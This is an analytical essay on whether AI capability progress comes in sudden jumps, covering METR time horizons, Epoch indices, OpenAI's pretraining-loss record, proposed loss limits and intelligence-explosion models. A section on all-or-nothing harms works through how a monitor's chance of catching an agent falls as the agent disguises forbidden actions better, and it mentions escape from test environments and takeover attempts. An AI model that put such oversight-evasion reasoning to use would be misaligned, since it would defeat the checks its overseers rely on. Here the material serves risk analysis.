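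A paradigm shift requires only that a new kind of technology replace the old one, not that it involve a single idea. In 1987 a new family of ceramic superconductors raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. Grace found 15 trends whose pace had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

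Many famous breakthroughs didn't produce a large jump, however. The clearest effect of the printing press on the number of books was faster growth, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the present era of AI in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Neither AlexNet nor computer chess showed a jump of more than ten years. These were the only two AI trends in the study, and Grace (2018) had already acknowledged in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that many well-informed people expected a jump and that the case for one might be stronger than it looked. There is now much more evidence from AI itself.

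### METR's time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the best-known measure of AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They give an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compare its results with how long the same tasks take human experts. For most tasks they pay experts to try, and average the times of those who succeed. The agent attempts each task six times. The researchers then fit a curve to its chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

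$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 0.5, doubling the task length from $h$ lowers the chance of success from 50 to 38 per cent. The same curve also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter.

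A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

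The first fit, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, and METR (2026) found the same doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. But that average combines a slow early stretch with a faster recent one. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the doubling time since 2024 at roughly three months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report of 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update. At that rate the horizon grows 10-fold each year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

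The chart has many critics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that its tasks are unrealistic and its human times come from a small, biased sample. METR accepts some of this, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes more open-ended work. The trend continued on tasks a program can check, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

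### A step and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether a faster trend had begun with a jump or progress had sped up gradually. It used four measures, which were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

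Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure: a single straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for *reasoning models* (which write out a chain of thought before they answer) and all other models, and five smooth curves that sped up at different rates. The steepest of the smooth curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

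Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, the pair of lines gave the best predictions, with a one-off step up for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, so the result may not extend to other kinds of work.

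In Epoch AI's later data, from September 2026, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started about 4.7 points above the old one, a step equal to nine months of progress at the old rate. Within about seven months, the faster growth had added as much again relative to the old trend, and after that it contributed more than the initial step.

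This looks like a small version of what happened with superconductors. But several of the smooth curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and the choice of curve can greatly change the size of a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better.

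### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, the score seems to have risen from about 153 to about 161. At the earlier pace of roughly 15.5 points a year, that rise would have taken six months. The figure of over eight months comes from multiplying the two months by 4.28, Anthropic's estimate of the speedup in progress. AI Impacts' definition subtracts the two months that actually passed, which makes the jump between four and seven months.

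Other measures give different answers:

| Measure | Before | Mythos Preview | Approximate lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, its own models only | 153 | 161 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's scale, all companies | trend at 159.5 | 161, converted from Anthropic's index | 5 or 6 weeks |
| METR's 80 per cent horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 months |
| METR's 50 per cent horizon | 12 hours | about 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement | unclear |

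In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued from Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's scale that the model was very good at coding but not far off trend more broadly. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also reported that outside estimates put it on trend, but he thought Anthropic's index was more relevant because it probably includes more agentic coding, which matters more for automating AI research.

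But the two scores aren't independent. As a commenter on Todd's article pointed out, the 161 on Epoch's scale is Anthropic's own data, converted so that its models can be compared with those of OpenAI and Google. The conclusions probably differ largely because they use different sets of models to define the trend. In Epoch's data, Opus 4.6 scored 155, about 2 points below the trend line for the whole industry. A company that starts behind and catches up in one release will jump above its own trend but hardly above the industry's.

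Todd's other leading explanation was an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic couldn't keep multiplying size at that rate, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. Both facts fit a one-off jump, though Opus 4.7 came too soon to show whether a faster trend had started.

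METR's measurement couldn't settle the matter because the model was too capable for the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already described this problem with Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval spans about 13 months of progress, so it could hide a half-year jump or a stall. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and there were too few of them to establish what the model couldn't do.

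Ordinary tests hide jumps in a different way as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so even a much better model could gain only about 3 more points. An index like Epoch's is meant to avoid this by adding harder tests, but its scores then depend on which tests are included. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the scores of earlier models also shifted slightly.

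Release dates can also create a jump. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, it would have been only about two months ahead of the company's earlier trend. People inside a company may see a steady series of models where the public sees only one leap. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's progress looks about 1.9 times as fast as before when its recent unreleased models are included, which means the slope had changed. The public models alone could be consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace.

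A more basic objection to all these calculations comes from *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Five points on an index might be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. If so, the shape of the line on a chart doesn't show whether capability itself is rising steadily.

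Stretching the scale doesn't change which model is ahead, so the length of a model's lead is still useful evidence despite this objection. If the converted score for Mythos Preview is about right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it on Epoch's index 16 days later. Such a short lead is hard to reconcile with a general jump of many months, though Mythos Preview may have led for longer on coding or hacking.

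### Benchmarks and real work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these benchmarks with how AI agents performed inside two AI companies. At Google, the agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

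Some of this gap was predictable, because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an insider might do the same work up to ten times faster. But Naam finds a gap well beyond tenfold. He says it is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

The result depends heavily on asking for 80 per cent success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four numbers gives these horizons:

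| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The fit is rough, especially in the second row, which extends the curve to much shorter tasks than the four numbers cover. Still, it suggests that Naam and the people he criticises could both be right. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, and their 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, but they hardly became more dependable on short tasks. Progress was slow for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. The first row matters more to someone worried about an agent that can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

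Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the benchmark's recent pace. If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed the same size, dangerous systems would arrive later, but progress toward them would be no smoother. A widening gap would matter more, but Naam's evidence for one covers only a few months at one company.

### How large the steps have been

Epoch's September data contain 18 successive record-holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The largest jump after GPT-4 came with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which scored 6.6 points more than the record set twelve weeks earlier. Epoch fits a trend of 6 points a year to non-reasoning models, and at that rate o1-mini was about ten months early. But the record had risen by only 3 points a year between GPT-4 and o1-mini's release, and at that rate o1-mini was two years early.

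GPT-4 may have been a jump of similar size. It scored 126, while a version of GPT-3.5 from later in 2023 scored 113. At 6 points a year, that 13-point gap is about two years of progress. GPT-3.5 had first appeared roughly a year before GPT-4, so GPT-4 would have been about a year ahead of the trend. This is only a guess, because these data include no frontier trend from before GPT-4, but other companies did take nearly a year to match GPT-4.

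Since o1-mini, no record-holder has been more than about two months ahead of the new 14-point pace, and no model set a new record from June until the data end on 1 September. METR's November figures don't suggest a jump either. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached a 40-hour working week by August. In November, the best models were at about a week.

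On these indexes, jumps equal to a month or two of progress are common, one or two have equalled roughly one to two years, and none has equalled many years. The history is too short to rule out a jump of many years. If each new top score had a 5 per cent chance of being one, there would still be about a 42 per cent chance of seeing none in 17 attempts. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach at the present pace, because ten years of progress would now be about 140 points, almost four times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A far smaller jump could still be dangerous. One as large as o1-mini's, measured in months of progress, would use up the whole six-month safety margin in the earlier example.

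## How sudden abilities can come from a smooth curve

A safety margin can also run out without a jump on any index. An index averages many abilities, and one of them can appear quickly while the average climbs at its usual pace. Simple arithmetic accounts for some of this. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, one wrong step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$. If its errors are independent, it finishes the task with probability

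$$P = p^{n}$$

If the agent is 95 per cent accurate on each step, it completes a 100-step task 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. The same improvement appears as a 4-point gain on a plot of single-step accuracy and a roughly sixtyfold rise on a plot of finished tasks.

| Accuracy per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 100 steps at least once in 1,000 tries |
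|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |

The last column describes an agent that can fail and try again, such as one attacking a thousand separate companies. With repeated attempts, the ability appears earlier and more abruptly. A five-point gain in accuracy raises the agent's chance of success from 3 per cent to near certainty.

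How sudden this looks depends on how often someone tests. When errors are rare, $P \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step, so the ability appears when $\varepsilon$ falls to about $1/n$. If the error rate starts at 5 per cent and halves every year, success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6 per cent to 8, 28 and then 53 per cent over three years. This steep climb would look like a jump only to someone who tested just the first and last models.

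Real agents notice some of their mistakes. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right at first, and repairs four out of five errors, has an effective accuracy of 99 per cent. Learning to find and fix its errors in this way would raise its chance of completing a 100-step task from 0.6 to 37 per cent, even if its first attempts got no better.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. They called an ability *emergent* if extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). Wei and colleagues also noticed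 that the small models' loss on such tasks could improve while their scores stayed flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built on that observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden rise became gradual. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

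Small tests also make abilities look more sudden than they are. A model that succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time has about a three-in-four chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test, which would make it look the same as a model with no ability.

Later work supports much of this reply, but not the stronger claim that every sudden ability is an illusion. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data. Models with equal loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tests, they did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 (on a scale that isn't comparable with OpenAI's). This threshold remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit.

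New abilities have also remained hard to predict. Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues argued in 2024 that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option, as well as to the right one, and those probabilities don't follow a simple trend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the result to forecast when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method can give useful warning, but only about tasks that someone has already thought to test.

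### When the harm gives no partial credit

Schaeffer's argument is about which score researchers should use to study a model, but they can't choose what counts as success in a real attack. An intruder who completes 99 steps and sets off an alarm on the hundredth may have stolen nothing, and an agent that nearly escapes from a test environment is still inside it. When the harm is all-or-nothing, a score that gives no partial credit is accurate, and a sudden rise in that score means a sudden rise in danger.

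A safeguard can fail suddenly for the same reason. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of catching each forbidden action, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching an agent that needs to take 100 of them. If the agent gets better at disguise and the chance per action falls to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 63 per cent. A company that relied on long plans being nearly impossible to hide would then face an agent with a 37 per cent chance of going undetected, up from 0.6 per cent.

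People can still use a smooth underlying measure to predict sudden abilities. An evaluator who knows that an attack takes about 100 steps, and that accuracy is rising from 95 per cent, can work out roughly when the attack will start to succeed. But the evaluator needs to have picked the right attack, broken it into the right steps and guessed how often the agent will repair its own errors. Schaeffer's reply therefore helps much less with abilities that nobody is looking for than with dangers people have already identified.

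### What appeared as OpenAI's loss fell

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says AI companies usually guard this kind of figure closely.

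The loss is log-perplexity, an average over all the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the test text. With the usual natural logarithm, a loss of $L$ means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-L}$.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | useful chain-of-thought reasoning (GPT-4) |
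| 0.76 | 47% | a run of major mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown, not yet reached when Pachocki wrote |

Nothing in the middle column looks like a threshold. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. Loss itself is easier to forecast. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss before it had finished training the model.

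Mathematics is the best example of a sudden ability so far. OpenAI's staff had given their models open problems for more than a year. When they upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results, and Pachocki recalls the answers arriving one after another in a single chat thread. As recently as August 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, two METR researchers were checking public records to see whether language models had sped up discoveries in mathematics and other fields. By late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Google was producing proofs too.

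Open problems in mathematics are especially likely to show this pattern. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, just like the 100-step task. The problems also stay open only because the best mathematicians haven't solved them. A model could improve from a weak student to a strong professor and still solve none, then start solving many once it passed the people who had tried. A takeover attempt may likewise need a long chain of successes, and it has to beat a defence that stopped every earlier system.

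The loss record doesn't prove that lower loss caused the surge. Mowshowitz, in his post on OpenAI's essay, accepts Pachocki's account but points out that all aspects of the models tend to improve together, so some correlation is inevitable. A new model usually gets different reinforcement learning as well as a better base. But several companies had similar successes within weeks, so the surge can't be a quirk of how OpenAI measured its loss. Whatever the cause, a year of failed attempts on open problems had given little idea of how soon the successes would come.

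### Why loss fell faster in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the loss of OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes a newer internal model that also appears in the record. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

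The new pace leaves people much less time before the next window. Going from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about five or six months at the new pace and roughly three years at the old one.

An acceleration is the opposite of what scaling laws would suggest. These laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020, relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it. A common form is

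$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, and $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable. $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is small. In the 2020 work, ten times the computing power cut the loss by only about 11 per cent.

If $C$ grows by the same percentage every year, loss falls at a rate proportional to $L - E$, so it falls more slowly as it nears the floor, $E$. Suppose the floor is 0.5, an invented figure. As loss goes from 0.90 to 0.78, its distance from the floor shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28, so the pace should drop by 30 per cent. For loss to fall seven times as fast at 0.78 as it did at 0.90, $C$ would have to grow by about ten times as many powers of ten each year as before.

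OpenAI may have managed this by using up a backlog. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from 2025, describes how the growth of pretraining paused because companies ran short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, by one estimate, and continuing the old trend would have used around half of them for three months. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

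In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the best explanation so far for the bend in METR's graph is that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the research it had stored up, and ran the result on computers it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Pachocki's essay is consistent with this explanation, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing some of the work.

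The early part of the record also makes the sevenfold figure less startling. Loss fell by 0.08 in the roughly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for most of the next three years. METR's slow line averages that fast year with the long stall, and the pace in 2026 is only about twice that of the fast year. Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so it offers a rough comparison. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. A company with less of a backlog should show a smaller bend.

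If this explanation is right, the fast pace should fade once the backlog is gone, unless something else replaces it. That is only partly reassuring, because the backlog is the kind of overhang people worry about, and mathematicians experienced its release as a sudden change. Progress was slow on average over the four years, but the new abilities didn't arrive evenly.

### Could the bend be a measurement error?

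Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks it is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text. A small sample of one company's code could favour some models for reasons that have little to do with general ability. For example, if earlier OpenAI models wrote part of that code, later ones might predict it unusually well.

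The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is another possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.91 per token becomes about 0.96 with no change in the model. That increase would equal two years of progress at METR's slow rate. It would have hidden real improvement in the middle of the record, and correcting for it could lower METR's ratio from seven to about four. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

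Microsoft has provided a partial check. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company's model can reach similar scores on OpenAI's code, it is less likely that OpenAI's recent gains come only from familiarity with that code.

What happens after pretraining is a larger problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index stay fairly straight when the trend in OpenAI's loss bends. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, for instance to reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise scores while loss hardly changes. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way during the stall and mainly through better pretraining afterwards, which would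 have kept the indices fairly straight throughout. The indices alone would therefore have shown neither the sharp bend in loss nor the rush of mathematical results that same year.

### Setting a limit before knowing what lies beyond it

Pachocki doesn't think anyone can list the abilities to expect at a given loss, so he proposes to limit how low the loss can go. Developers would agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring the chain of thought. They would then agree on the next level and milestone. He also wants shared standards in place by the time anyone first uses such a model, both for evaluating it and for challenging the case that it is safe.

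This is a sensible response to thresholds that nobody can predict. If a dangerous ability arrives all at once, a rule triggered by that ability may take effect too late, but developers can measure loss throughout training and stop at a set level. The levels would need to be chosen carefully. Pachocki points out that nobody knows where the floor is, and that smaller improvements in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models get near it. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow a bigger leap each time.

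Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published his own company's loss curve in reply. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

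| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. The first three models resemble the agent that learns to repair its own errors. Their first guesses about the next token were about equally good, but the later models had learned to do much more with those guesses.

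A limit would also change what developers do. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue aims nobody intended. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they could also spend the wait finding better ways to train models. Lifting the limit would then let them apply those improvements all at once, much as gw thinks happened at OpenAI in 2026. A limit could therefore make smooth progress sudden, unless the milestone made the next models safer.

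Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor. These measures cover more of the danger than a loss limit does, but unpredicted abilities are easiest to miss in tests of finished models. The two approaches have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

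Losses would be hard to compare across companies, which use different tokenizers and test texts. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would correct for the different tokenizers. Companies could also share a test text, but the more people who have it, the harder it is to keep out of training data.

No common limit existed by early December 2026, but one company had on its own delayed a training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if security work fell short. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

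## Whether AI that does AI research would make progress explosive

Pachocki credits AI with only a smaller part of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026. If AI's contribution grew, progress could become extremely fast without any single jump. A slightly better model would do slightly better research, which would produce the next model a little sooner. That model would do better research still. Good's intelligence explosion and Christiano's forecast that superintelligence might be a year away both depend on this loop.

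*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops in which AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software, designing better chips, or helping build more chip factories. The software loop could be the fastest because better algorithms can run on chips that AI companies already own.

### The arithmetic of the loop

The strength of the software loop depends on $r$, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If people have put 1,000 researcher-years into AI software so far, $r$ is the number of doublings in quality that another 1,000 would produce. Software quality means how much AI a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, so doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI research.

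Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of software quality needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the doubling before it, but the AI workforce doing that research has become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

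| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | First ten doublings | Next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 511 years | over 500,000 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12 years | 70 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years | 12 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months | 19 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. According to *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a thousandfold increase in effective computing power has recently been enough for an advance of one GPT generation. With $r = 2$, the loop would produce the first such advance in 20 months and the second less than three weeks later.

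Taken literally, $r = 2$ allows infinitely many doublings within about 20.5 months. This can't happen, because software must have some best possible form, and $r$ would fall as AI approached it. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds another obstacle, the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the $r = 2$ case, the tenth doubling would have to take eight days, but pretraining alone now takes weeks or months. A loop with a fixed generation time could still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord thinks people have neglected this middle case.

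A weak feedback loop could also cause a burst of fast progress. Suppose software quality had been doubling every six months, and full automation suddenly made research eight times as fast. With $r = 0.5$, the next four doublings would take about three weeks, six weeks, three months and six months. Progress that would have taken two years at the old rate would take just over eleven months. The burst would then be over, with the fifth doubling taking a year. So even with $r$ below 1, which rules out an explosion, AI could exceed the safety margins that evaluators had been relying on within a year.

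### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has accumulated. If software quality doubled twelve times while cumulative research effort doubled ten times, $r$ is 1.2. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought also use 1.2 as their central value in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. That range covers both a feedback loop that dies out and one that becomes explosive. If equal proportional steps within it were equally likely, the chance that $r$ is above 1 would be about 58 per cent.

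Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off such an explosion. Davidson and Houlden later estimated its size. They think it would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they give about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, which came from both chips and software, but the loop would have to match them through software alone. Growth in computing power would add further progress.

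Davidson and Houlden also cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess at what a millionfold gain might mean. A company might start with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their caution seems right, given how much depends on an input that could be 0.4 or 3.6.

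Some later work makes an explosion look less likely. Ord concludes that growth towards a vertical line is harder to achieve than models based on $r$ had suggested. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

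That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ideas can get harder to find even when $r$ is above 1. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 78 per cent more research than the one before, but it still arrives sooner because the researchers have become twice as productive. Progress speeds up as long as their productivity grows faster than the amount of research each doubling takes.

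### Whether experiments would run short of chips

Historical estimates of $r$ may credit researchers with some progress that came from larger and more numerous experiments, because computing power grew along with research effort. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu has pointed out that software progress and hardware growth have run at very similar rates, both in AI and in other kinds of software, which suggests that each depends on the other. If so, $r$ would be lower with hardware fixed than historical estimates suggest, perhaps much lower.

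How much lower depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

where R&D compute is the computing power available for research. If AI multiplies research labour by $L$ and the chips stay the same, progress speeds up by a factor of $L^{0.55}$, with no upper limit. Economists also use models in which the two inputs are harder to substitute. With the same weights and an *elasticity of substitution* (a measure of how easily one input can replace the other) of 0.5, the speed-up is

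$$\frac{1}{0.55/L + 0.45}$$

which can never exceed about 2.2, however many AI researchers there are.

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed-up in Greenblatt's model | Speed-up if labour and chips are hard to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2.2 |

The two models predict nearly the same effects from small improvements in labour but vastly different effects from large ones. Experience with AI assistants that only double what researchers can do would therefore be of little help in predicting what happens when AI does all the research.

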